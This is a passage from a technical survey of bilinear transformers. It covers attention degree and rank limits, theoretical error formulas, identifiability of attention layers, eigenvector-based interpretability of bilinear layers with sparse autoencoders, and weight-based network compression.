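The matrix A plays the same role as S in a quadratic network, but it has a different vector on each side. Its antisymmetric part, which cancels in a bilinear layer, therefore affects the score. For example, a verb can attend strongly to an earlier noun while a noun barely attends to an earlier verb. Most layers have several heads, each with its own matrices. Q and K have one row for each dimension of the head, often 64 or 128, so the rank of A is at most the head width.

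Standard attention applies softmax to the scores and uses the resulting weights to average the vectors Vx_b, where V is the value matrix. Softmax is not a polynomial, because its weights vary with the input but always lie between 0 and 1.

### Bilinear attention and its degree

Bilinear attention computes two scores for every pair of positions, with separate query and key matrices, and multiplies them. Position a receives

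o_a = Σ_b (x_aᵀA₁x_b)(x_aᵀA₂x_b) Vx_b

where b runs over the positions up to a. The weights need not add up to one, and they can be negative, so a position can subtract what it reads. A simpler variant uses the same matrices for both scores, which turns the product into a square and makes every weight positive or zero.

Each score has degree 2, so the pattern of weights has degree 4, and the value vector raises the degree to 5. Two of the five factors come from the attending position and three from the position it attends to. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this remains true with a causal mask, which removes the weights for later positions, and with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by fixed angles that depend on their positions.

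A bilinear layer after the attention doubles the degree to 10. A second such block takes these degree-10 polynomials as input, so two blocks have degree 100. The table compares this with attention that uses a single score and no softmax.

| Attention | One attention layer | One block with a bilinear layer | Two blocks | Six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 3 | 6 | 36 | 46,656 |
| Bilinear | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

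These degrees are nominal because the residual stream also keeps lower-degree terms. Without biases, one bilinear block produces terms of degree 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. Doubling every vector in the sequence multiplies the output of a bilinear attention layer by 32. With softmax, the output is still a weighted average of the value vectors, so it is never longer than the longest of them.

### What the pattern can express

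Let q¹ and k¹ be the query and key for the first score, and q² and k² those for the second, each with h entries. The product of the two dot products is itself a dot product:

(q¹·k¹)(q²·k²) = (q¹ ⊗ q²)·(k¹ ⊗ k²)

Here q¹ ⊗ q² is the list of all h² products of an entry of q¹ with an entry of q². The table of weights for t positions is therefore a t × h² matrix times an h² × t matrix, so its rank is at most h². With a single score the limit is h, and with a squared score it is h(h+1)/2, because each product of two different entries appears twice in the list.

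The limit matters when many positions must each attend to a different match. Suppose n items appear early in a text, and n later positions must each read from the matching item. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is n. With a head width of 64, bilinear attention can produce this table exactly for 4,096 items by giving each item a two-part address. The first score is 1 if the first parts agree, the second is 1 if the second parts agree, and the product is 1 only if both do. With 5,000 items, no choice of queries and keys produces the table exactly, and the squared errors add up to at least 904.

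Softmax has no such limit. Even a head of width 2 can handle any number of items placed around a circle. Each item then scores highest with itself, and multiplying all the scores by a large enough number gives the match nearly all the weight. The scores may have to be very large, though. With 100 items, they must reach about 2,300 to reduce a neighbouring item's weight to one percent of the match's.

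Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not make bilinear attention more concentrated, as it does with softmax. If both scores are 0, 1, 2 and 4 at four positions, their products give weights of 0, 1, 4 and 16, and the last position has 76 percent of the total. Softmax would give it 83 percent. Doubling the scores leaves the last position at 76 percent in bilinear attention but raises it to 98 percent with softmax. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes the difference in terms of kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two vectors are. Bilinear attention corresponds to a polynomial kernel of degree 2, whereas softmax approximates a Gaussian kernel, which can represent any continuous function arbitrarily well.

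The rank limit applies to the table before masking. The causal mask alone can give the table full rank, since a table of ones has rank 1 but its lower triangle has full rank. The limit of h² still holds whenever a group of later positions reads from a group of earlier ones, as in the matching task.

The same identity can reduce the compute that bilinear attention needs on long texts. One can keep a running sum of the products of k¹ ⊗ k² with the value vectors and have each new position read from this sum, instead of comparing every pair of positions. For t positions and a head width of h, compute then grows as th³ instead of t²h, so the method saves compute once t exceeds h². Riggs gives a threshold of 1,600 positions for a head width of 128, but the growth rates he describes imply about 16,384. Bilinear attention also becomes less expressive than softmax at this length, because the rank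 limit starts to matter.

### Extending the error formulas to attention

The likeness between A and S has allowed theorists to extend some results about quadratic networks to attention. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, study labels that depend on the input only through the centred scores

h_ab = (x_aᵀSx_b − δ_ab tr S) / √d

where δ_ab is 1 if a equals b and 0 otherwise. They use the same matrix for queries and keys, so S is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. With one token, one layer and a linear output, the model is exactly a quadratic network with centred hidden units. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, and their number T is fixed. The dimension d tends to infinity, while the rank of S grows in proportion to d and the number of training sequences in proportion to d².

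For one layer with softmax, they find that the lowest error any method could achieve is the same as for the quadratic network with (T² + T − 2)/2 times as many examples. This factor is the number of independent measurements of S that one sequence provides. Since S is symmetric, T tokens have T(T+1)/2 different scores. Adding a number to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax output, but the table of scores stays symmetric only if every row gets the same number, so one measurement is lost per sequence. With 100 dimensions and a matrix S of rank 20, the best method recovers S from 1,800 examples in the quadratic network, from 900 sequences of two tokens, or from 360 sequences of three.

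These numbers are the same for any finite softmax sharpness. But if the label shows only which token has the highest score, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n and never reaches zero. Boncoraglio and colleagues work out this case for two tokens.

They derive the formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, though they think a proof is possible. A message-passing algorithm reaches the optimal error in their simulations. Training with Adam gives a larger error, but averaging the matrices S from several runs lowers it to about the optimum. Both methods seem to recover S perfectly at the predicted number of examples, and nobody has explained why.

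The model also allows stacked attention layers with residual connections. If the value matrices are identity matrices and there are no MLPs, each layer only mixes the original tokens, so its input is BX for some T × T matrix B, where the rows of X are the tokens. The layer's scores are then BXSXᵀBᵀ, which can be computed from the original tokens' scores, XSXᵀ. This gives a formula for any fixed depth, but evaluating it for more than one layer requires estimating several matrices from observations with correlated noise, which is an unsolved problem. The explicit results therefore cover only one head in one layer.

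The same obstacle arises for bilinear attention even in a single layer. Its pattern is the product of two scores with different matrices S₁ and S₂, so it fits their definition apart from the centring on the diagonal. Because there are two matrices to learn, the formula again contains the unsolved problem.

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with weight decay by computing the error at the global minimum of the penalised squared loss. The setting is again one softmax head with shared queries and keys and Gaussian tokens, and the value matrix is fixed at the identity. As in a quadratic network, weight decay penalises the trace of S. The formulas contain the same integral J as those of Erba and colleagues for quadratic networks. Many eigenvalues of the learned matrix are again exactly zero, and with enough data the nonzero eigenvalues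 split into two separate groups.

The matrix S can be trained directly, entry by entry, or through the query–key matrix W, with S equal to WWᵀ up to scale. Training W gives a lower error, although training S directly can represent more matrices. If the target's eigenvalues follow a power law, the layer learns the target's directions one after another, starting with the strongest, and the error falls as a power law. Ben Arous and colleagues proved this pattern for quadratic networks.

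*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* states these results as claims with a proof sketch. They depend on a stability condition, which the researchers checked numerically for every case they plotted. Simulations with Adam at 100 dimensions agree with the predicted error, but no theorem shows that gradient descent reaches the global minimum. The data also differ from text because the tokens are independent of each other and all the structure lies in the labels, whereas a language model has to learn mainly from how words depend on each other. According to *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (2026), fundamental questions about the optimisation of attention layers remain open.

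### Recovering an attention layer from its function

More is known about identifiability. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study attention with one score and no softmax, where position a receives the sum of (x_aᵀAx_b)Vx_b over all positions b. They prove that, for sequences of at least two tokens and almost all weights, a single head's function determines A and V up to multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it.

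The proof shows why a second position helps. The terms that contain only x₁ are the entries of Vx₁ times x₁ᵀAx₁. Because polynomials factor in only one way, these terms determine V and the symmetric part of A. The terms with one factor from x₁ and two from x₂ contain x₁ᵀAx₂ and determine the rest of A. Q and K are not unique, as with the hidden units of a one-output quadratic network, because replacing them with CQ and C⁻ᵀK for any invertible matrix C leaves A unchanged. The function therefore doesn't determine what an individual query or key dimension means.

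This argument also works for one head of bilinear attention. The terms with two factors from a later position and three from an earlier one are the product of two scores and an entry of the value vector. If A₁ and A₂ have rank two or more, neither score factors further, so the function determines A₁, A₂ and V up to rescaling and swapping A₁ with A₂.

With several heads the output is a sum of such products, and the argument fails. For attention with one score, heads can even mix. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two heads and v₁ and v₂ their value vectors, then

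s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ = ½(s₁ + s₂)(v₁ + v₂) + ½(s₁ − s₂)(v₁ − v₂)

so two different heads can give the same output, much like the rotated hidden units of a quadratic network. The new heads have the matrices A₁ + A₂ and A₁ − A₂, whose rank is usually twice as high, so narrow heads generally rule this out. In bilinear attention, the mixed weights would also have to be products of two scores, which they generally are not.

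Henry and colleagues extend their theorem to stacks of any depth with one head per layer and at least three tokens. For almost all weights, the only ways to change the weights without changing the function are to rescale layers, to change Q and K within a layer as above, and to transform one layer's output by an invertible matrix that the next layer undoes. A stack of six layers with 512 dimensions and heads of full width has about 4.7 million weights, but its functions have only about 1.8 million independent directions. The ratio of weights to independent directions approaches three as stacks get deeper. Henry and colleagues give a ratio of 1.5, but they count only half of the three full matrices in each layer.

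The theorem does not cover MLPs, multiple attention heads or residual connections. Henry and colleagues expect residual connections to remove the freedom to rescale layers, because they add terms of different degrees.

Softmax makes a single head easier to identify. Henry and colleagues prove that the function of a softmax head determines A and V completely, with no freedom to rescale them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a similar result for one softmax layer with several heads, once heads that share a query–key matrix are merged. Heads with different query–key matrices have linearly independent exponential weights, so they cannot be mixed as in the formula above.

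For deep softmax attention, Henry and colleagues only conjecture that the freedom is the same as without softmax, except for rescaling. They checked the number of independent directions numerically in networks with two layers, three tokens and up to ten dimensions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still calls the deep case an open problem, and *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) has since studied it.

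### Bilinear MLPs with softmax attention

The algebra would be of limited use if bilinear models performed much worse than standard ones. Replacing only the MLPs with bilinear layers lowers performance little, if at all. In Shazeer's tests, bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, a gated layer that has a smooth nonlinear function and is used in many current language models.

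Pearce and colleagues compared the layer types in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, which they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows final losses. ReGLU is a gated layer that uses ReLU.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

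The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent fewer passes through the data. Each pass took longer, so the difference almost disappeared when all models trained for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues note that faster implementations could change this. They report the same pattern at every model size they tried, but give figures only for this size.

They converted TinyLlama, a pretrained model that uses SwiGLU, to a bilinear one. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is x·sigmoid(βx), with β = 1 in TinyLlama. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function reduces to x/2, which is linear, and the layer becomes bilinear. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same training without the change to β, so the bilinear model assigned the correct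 token about 5 percent less probability on geometric average.

The gap was still shrinking when the conversion ended. TinyLlama had originally trained on 3 trillion tokens, and Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule for lowering β, so a longer or better-tuned conversion might leave a smaller gap.

### Replacing softmax as well

To test how removing softmax from attention affects training, Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The models covered each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference, but bilinear attention slowed training, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4 percent more batches.

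This number could be too high or too low. Bilinear attention has two sets of query and key matrices, which gave these models about 10 percent more parameters. Riggs tried to correct for this with differential attention, another design with two attention patterns, but it performed so badly that he suspected poor settings or an error in his code. The softmax models also ran much faster because they used optimised GPU code. Riggs treated all models as equally fast per step, since bilinear attention could also have efficient code.

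Given these problems, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax. This range is his judgement, not a statistical interval, and with only one model per combination, the variation between runs is unknown.

In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small (roughly 120 million parameters), the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs thinks the more likely explanation is that other people had tuned his training code for softmax models of exactly that size. The other possibility is that bilinear models improve faster with size. If he is right, the 4 percent figure may also overstate the performance loss, since the larger models used the same code. Separating the two explanations would require tuning both kinds of model at several sizes, which he left to future work.

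There is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to use these runs as evidence for polynomial transformers. The models contain RMSNorm, and they also normalise queries and keys, which divides each score by the lengths of the two vectors. With a squared score, the pattern would still be a ratio of polynomials, because

((q·k) / (|q||k|))² = (q·k)² / (|q|²|k|²)

With two different scores, the denominator is |q¹||k¹||q²||k²|, and the square roots in these lengths do not cancel. The experiment therefore measures only the performance lost by removing softmax from a normalised transformer. Making the whole network a polynomial could reduce performance more, because the network would then have to train without normalisation.

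Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers "perform comparably to standard transformers on natural language tasks", and cite four works. Only Riggs's post tests bilinear attention in a language model. Pearce and colleagues kept softmax, Dooms and colleagues trained image classifiers, and Sharkey's note is about algebra. The claim is well supported for bilinear MLPs, but the support for models without softmax comes from a handful of runs by one person, using about $500 of computing.

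How much this matters depends on what the models are for. Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy bilinear models at the frontier if they were, say, 50 percent less efficient. He sees a use for smaller bilinear models built for single tasks such as driving, where reliability could justify the lower efficiency. He also expects that training models to be easier to interpret would reduce their performance further. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that bilinear models are useful as test cases for interpretability even if they never match standard ones.

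Most interpretability research on bilinear language models has avoided the loss in performance by keeping softmax attention. The three models that Pearce and colleagues trained for their analysis, with 6, 12 and 16 layers, all use standard attention, as does the converted TinyLlama. The two-layer attention model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is an exception.

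## Reading single bilinear layers in trained models

Pearce and colleagues (ICLR 2025) study trained models one bilinear layer at a time. Each layer is an exact quadratic function of its input, even if the model uses softmax attention. They report that a few eigenvectors often account for most of a layer's output in a given direction, and that people can often recognise what these eigenvectors respond to. These findings are empirical, since the algebra guarantees only that the eigenvectors exist and that all of them together reproduce the layer.

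### The eigenvector method

The method starts from an output direction u whose meaning is already known. The eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of its interaction matrix turn the output into a sum of separate squares:

u·g(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Each term involves only one eigenvector. One then ranks the terms by the absolute value of the eigenvalue λ, keeps the top few and tries to work out what each responds to.

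The full sum is exact for any weights, including random ones. Gated layers that keep their nonlinear function have no such formula. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that one can stack a gated layer's three matrices into a three-index array, but the layer's computation doesn't use the index that numbers the matrices.

Dropping terms changes the output for an input x by at most μ|x|², where μ is the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues hope that such bounds could eventually support safety guarantees, but this one is loose. In their six-layer language model, normalisation gives the inputs a squared length of about 512, so dropping eigenvalues of up to 0.1 could change the output by as much as 51. By comparison, a term with an eigenvalue of 0.6 contributes only 0.6 when the input's overlap with its eigenvector is average.

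Truncation works well if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, which is not the case for random weights. In a symmetric matrix with 300 rows and independent Gaussian entries, the squares of the ten largest eigenvalues make up only about 12 percent of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues.

### Handwritten digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each classifier consists of a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear map to ten scores. The whole model is therefore a two-layer quadratic network with ten outputs, and each output direction has a known meaning because it corresponds to a class.

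Each eigenvector, mapped back to the pixels, forms an image with positive and negative regions. Because the formula squares the dot product, an input that matches only one region gives a large value, while an input that matches both gives a small one. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally match signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For trousers, the top eigenvector matches the gap between the legs.

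These descriptions are human judgements, and a single eigenvector can be misleading. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images with the highest values on the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector matches horizontal lines in the centre of the image and probably cancels the response to 4s.

In a model with 300 dimensions, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, and this drop shrank exponentially as more were kept. The top eigenvectors were also similar between training runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 over five runs per model size. The similarity was generally higher for larger models. It was lower between models of very different sizes, at 0.5 to 0.6 between models with 30 and 300 dimensions.

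The algebra gives no reason to expect this agreement, even between two models that compute the same function. Suppose a classifier's score is 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels. If the embedding leaves the pixels unchanged, the eigenvectors correspond to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the embedding multiplies x₂ by ten and the layer's weights compensate, the function is the same but the eigenvectors correspond to x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ − 10x₂. Similar eigenvectors across runs therefore suggest that training also produces similar internal coordinates, at least in these small classifiers.

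### Noise, weight decay and overfitting

Without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where few digits have any ink. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs during training removed these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the earlier experiments, which added noise before every layer, accuracy also rose from 98.05 to 98.34 percent.

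Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. The main text reports a lower-rank spectrum with more noise, but the measurements in an appendix show the opposite. They use the quantity

(|λ₁| + … + |λ_d|)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

which equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. It rose with noise and fell with weight decay. Noise concentrated each eigenvector on fewer pixels, whereas weight decay hardly changed the eigenvectors themselves.

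A short calculation makes the appendix more plausible. If every entry of the input receives independent noise of variance σ², the output xᵀQx fluctuates with variance

4σ²|Qx|² + 2σ⁴(λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Under squared loss, training on noisy inputs adds this variance to the loss. The second term penalises one eigenvalue of 4 four times as heavily as four eigenvalues of 1, so it favours spreading the output over several eigenvectors. Weight decay in the one-output theory penalises the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, which is 4 in both cases. Classifiers are normally trained on cross-entropy, not squared loss, so this calculation can only suggest an explanation.

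Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to predict how the classifier would fail. From a set of leading eigenvectors, they computed patterns that each overlap with one eigenvector and are orthogonal to the others. Adding such a pattern to the test images lowered accuracy more than adding a pixel-shuffled copy, and moved the predictions towards the chosen digit. In a model trained without noise, a pattern confined to edge pixels that are active in less than 1 percent of images also worked. Because they constructed these patterns from the weights without running the model, the result is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the classifier's decisions.

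### A labelling rule with a known answer

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set a challenge to work out the rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule labelled an image "true" if it resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or the complement of that image, with light and dark exchanged. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the challenge's network, so they trained a bilinear model on the same task. The interaction matrix for "true" minus "false" had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. Two much smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

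Earlier participants solved the original challenge by combining several methods, with access to the data and a hint. The eigenvectors gave the answer without the data or the hint, but the rule suits the method unusually well. A vector that is positive on the target's strokes and negative elsewhere has a large squared dot product with both the target and its complement, so a single squared unit can compute nearly the whole rule. Without biases, the model fitted quadratic patterns that did not generalise well. A rule with several interacting parts would be a harder test of the method.

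### Language models

In a one-layer language model, output directions can come from the tokens it predicts. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories and took the direction for "swim" minus the average for nine other verbs. Without this subtraction, the eigenvectors mostly picked up grammar that applies to any verb. With it, one positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one to water in other contexts, such as rain, puddles and baths. The leading positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which a verb can follow, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" might begin "swimsuit".

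Deeper models have no such labels for the outputs of their middle layers, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations before and after the MLPs of the six-layer model. An SAE expresses each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Each of their SAEs had 2,048 features and kept the 30 strongest for each token.

The main example is a pair of features in the output of layer 4 that point in nearly opposite directions. Both respond to words such as "not" and "never", but one raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe", while the other raises the scores of negative words such as "bad" and "sad". The first becomes active when a feature for negative sentiment and a feature for negation occur together, and neither activates it much alone. The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66.

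The circuit has two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign, as the algebra predicts for a product of two perpendicular directions, such as x₁x₂. It is therefore close to a single product of sentiment and negation. The eigenvalues are also too large to be accidental, because a random symmetric matrix with 512 rows and entries of standard deviation 0.004, the typical size of an interaction between features here, has eigenvalues of up to about 0.18.

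The two eigenvectors still leave out much of the feature's behaviour. Their combined value has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, 44 and 58 percent. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are.

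A broader test covered many features in the six-layer model and in two models they trained on FineWeb web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million. They studied one layer in each model, about two thirds of the way through. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. All the eigenvectors together would give a correlation of 1, because these SAEs pass on an active feature's value unchanged.

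These averages include only inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues excluded the other inputs because noise dominates them and lowers the correlation. In the six-layer model, a feature is active on about 1.5 percent of tokens on average. The measure tests only whether two eigenvectors predict how strongly a feature responds once it is active. An approximation that also gave high values on thousands of tokens where the feature was inactive would score just as well. Predicting when a feature becomes active matters at least as much to someone who wants to know when a model will behave in a certain way.

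### How the output directions bring data back in

Unlike eigenvectors, which are computed from the weights, SAE features are learned by training on activations. For the 16-layer model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. The correlations in the table are for approximations with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time of the SAE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
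|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The bilinear layer is the same in every column, yet the mean correlation more than triples, so whether a layer looks low-rank depends heavily on the directions in which one examines it. Perhaps a well-trained SAE finds the directions that function as units in the layer's computation. That would be encouraging, but the usual measures of SAE quality hardly change as the correlation rises, so a researcher could not have used them to tell that the first SAE was unsuitable.

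Even well-trained SAEs can learn different features from the same activations. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the features differ materially when the SAEs have different random seeds or numbers of features. Two researchers could therefore compute exact interaction matrices for the same layer but study quite different sets of matrices. The features also have no labels. Names such as "negation" in the sentiment circuit came from looking at the inputs with the highest activations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls explanations based on a feature's activations correlational, because they describe the contexts in which it is active but not what it does.

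Instead of an SAE, one can use a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in the activations. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) did this in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* with a bilinear agent that searches mazes for cheese. They trained the probe on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position and 2,000 without. The probe's strongest component provided an output direction for the preceding layer. For that direction, the leading positive eigenvector responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the leading negative one suppressed the other patterns, so together they detected cheese.

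This method also depends on data, because a probe needs labelled examples. Oozeer and colleagues found it very hard to interpret the agent's layers without data, and they usually could not tell what an eigenvector meant from the inputs that activated it most strongly. One of those colleagues, Rigg, also co-wrote the work on language models, so the caution comes from someone who helped develop the method.

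The layer's input causes a similar problem in any deep model, because earlier layers compute it from the text. The weights of layer 4 determine exactly how the layer combines the directions of its input, but not which texts produce those directions. To connect eigenvectors to text, Pearce and colleagues compare them with features from a second SAE, trained on the layer's inputs. Decomposing several layers together avoids this step in models without attention, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.

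### Eigenvectors and concepts

Even with a perfect choice of output direction, an eigenvector need not correspond to one concept. Suppose that two features of the input never occur together, and that each should raise the output by the square of its strength. The product x₁x₂ is then zero on all the data, so the function

x₁² + 2cx₁x₂ + x₂²

fits equally well for every number c. Its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. For any c other than zero, however small, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and both mix the two features in equal parts. Weight decay does not resolve this in the one-output theory, because the absolute values of the eigenvalues add up to 2 for every c between −1 and 1. At c = 1 the matrix has rank one, and a single eigenvector represents both features. A low rank can thus result from merging unrelated concepts.

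Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in language models than in image classifiers, because most words and contexts are absent from any given text. They give the example of digits that each occupy only one quarter of an image, where the eigenvectors would probably combine unrelated shapes from all four quarters.

Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, which can also hide concepts. If two directions of equal length and importance are 60 degrees apart, the leading eigenvector is their average and the next is their difference, so neither original direction appears among the eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, directly to the layer's tensor, which would allow directions that are not perpendicular.

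*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) instead fits quadratic features to the activations of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model. In one version, each feature is a weighted sum of squared projections onto a few directions, not necessarily perpendicular, from a shared dictionary. A feature's eigenvectors show which region of activation space it responds to. In one hand-picked example, the feature is active on years, and its eigenvectors show how the model arranges them.

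Autoencoders with different assumptions about the features recovered the same subspace but learned different dictionary entries. This resembles the one-output quadratic network, where the function determines the space that the hidden units span but not the individual units. The eigenvectors describe the autoencoder exactly but describe Qwen only approximately, because the autoencoder is fitted to data. The autoencoder reconstructs products of activations, so it can't distinguish an activation from its negative.

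### Whether weight decay explains the low rank

The theory of one-output quadratic networks may explain the low rank, since weight decay there acts as a nuclear-norm penalty and sets small eigenvalues to zero. Stronger weight decay did lower the effective number of eigenvalues in the image classifiers. Weight decay is also equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty in a bilinear layer with one output if the entries of D are fixed at +1 or −1, because the matrix for hidden unit h has nuclear norm |L_h||R_h| and the unit's weight-decay penalty, |L_h|² + |R_h|², is at least twice that.

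But in the trained models, D is also learned and subject to weight decay. If the size s of a hidden unit is the product of the lengths of L_h, R_h and the corresponding column of D, then the smallest penalty for that unit is 3s^(2/3). One unit of size 8 has a penalty of 12, while eight units of size 1 have a total penalty of 24, so weight decay now favours a few large hidden units. However, all outputs share these units, so this does not determine the rank of any particular interaction matrix. The theorems about nuclear norms do not cover this penalty, which is no longer convex. Training also used AdamW, which does not minimise the penalised loss.

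Low rank can have simpler causes. Oozeer and colleagues recovered the full performance of their maze agent with two eigenvectors per channel, but their layers have no matrix D, so each channel is a single product of two linear functions and has at most two nonzero eigenvalues however the agent is trained. The result for the agent's last layer is more informative, because one eigenvector per action was enough to solve nearly all the mazes even though many other eigenvalues were substantial. But mazes may be a lenient test, since the agent could still solve them, though more slowly, after the researchers disabled its entire last convolutional layer.

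The task may also need only a few directions. In Erba and colleagues' formulas, the learned eigenvalues are a noisy, shrunken version of the target's, so a low-rank target produces a low-rank network if there are enough data. In the 16-layer model, the quality of the two-eigenvector approximation varied with the SAE even though the model's weights stayed the same, so weight decay on the model cannot explain that variation.

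Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical language models with different amounts of weight decay, including none, and comparing the eigenvalues for SAE features with those for random output directions in the same layer. Pearce and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for all three of their models. If the low rank persisted without weight decay, the nuclear norm could not be its main cause. If the low rank appeared only for SAE features, it would reflect the choice of directions at least as much as the layer. A theoretical explanation would also need a theorem that covers many outputs sharing hidden units, a trained D and the AdamW optimiser.

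## Comparing and compressing whole networks from their weights

In a stack of bilinear layers, one can work out from the weights which of a layer's outputs the later layers use, though not from that layer's eigenvectors alone. This is possible because the whole stack is a single polynomial, which the layers store as a tree. Dooms and colleagues use the tree to find and remove the dimensions between layers that matter least to the whole network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use it to measure how similar two networks' functions are. Both methods work without data and have guarantees, but the guarantees apply to the array of coefficients that the tree represents, and in networks with more than one layer, two different arrays can represent the same function.

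### Ranking dimensions by their effect on the whole network

Suppose the first layer of a network outputs p = 10x₁² and q = x₂², and the second layer computes 0.001p² + q². The network then computes 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, so q matters more than p, even though p would seem ten times as important from the first layer alone.

Dooms and colleagues' algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), takes this into account. Each layer's coefficients form a third-order tensor, called a core. Let T be the array of coefficients for the whole network, and let its norm ‖T‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

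Orthogonalisation starts at the input. The algorithm arranges a core as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then factors it into RQ, where Q has orthonormal rows. It keeps Q as the new core and multiplies R into both inputs of the next core, so the network's function stays the same. In the example, the first layer now outputs x₁² and x₂², and the second layer has the coefficients 0.1 and 1. After the last layer, the norm of the final matrix equals ‖T‖.

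Diagonalisation then works back from the output. At each connection between layers, it computes a symmetric matrix called the Gram matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in the space between the two layers, and each eigenvalue is the amount its direction contributes to ‖T‖². In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 for x₂² and 0.01 for x₁². Truncation keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

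For a network with L layers of width h, the running time grows as L·h⁴. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the tighter limit, because the algorithm writes out whole cores with about h³ entries. At a width of 4,096, a core has about 69 billion entries, or 275 gigabytes at four bytes each.

A bilinear layer may have no best approximation with fewer hidden units. ODT avoids this problem by instead reducing the number of dimensions between layers, which at each connection is a matrix problem that has a best solution.

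### The bound on the norm

Removing a dimension from a connection removes it from every copy of that connection in the tree. A network with three layers has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 copies, and one with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1. If the discarded eigenvalues at each connection add up to at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the total, then the truncated network's array T′ satisfies

‖T − T′‖ ≤ ε‖T‖

For a relative error of 10 percent, one can discard 0.067 percent of the squared norm at each connection in a three-layer network, or 0.008 percent in a six-layer network.

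Dooms and colleagues print a slightly different condition, which sums the squares of the eigenvalues and is too weak. For example, if one eigenvalue is 1 and a hundred others are 0.01, the small ones make up only 1 percent of the sum of squares but half of ‖T‖². The condition above follows from the standard proof for tree-shaped tensors.

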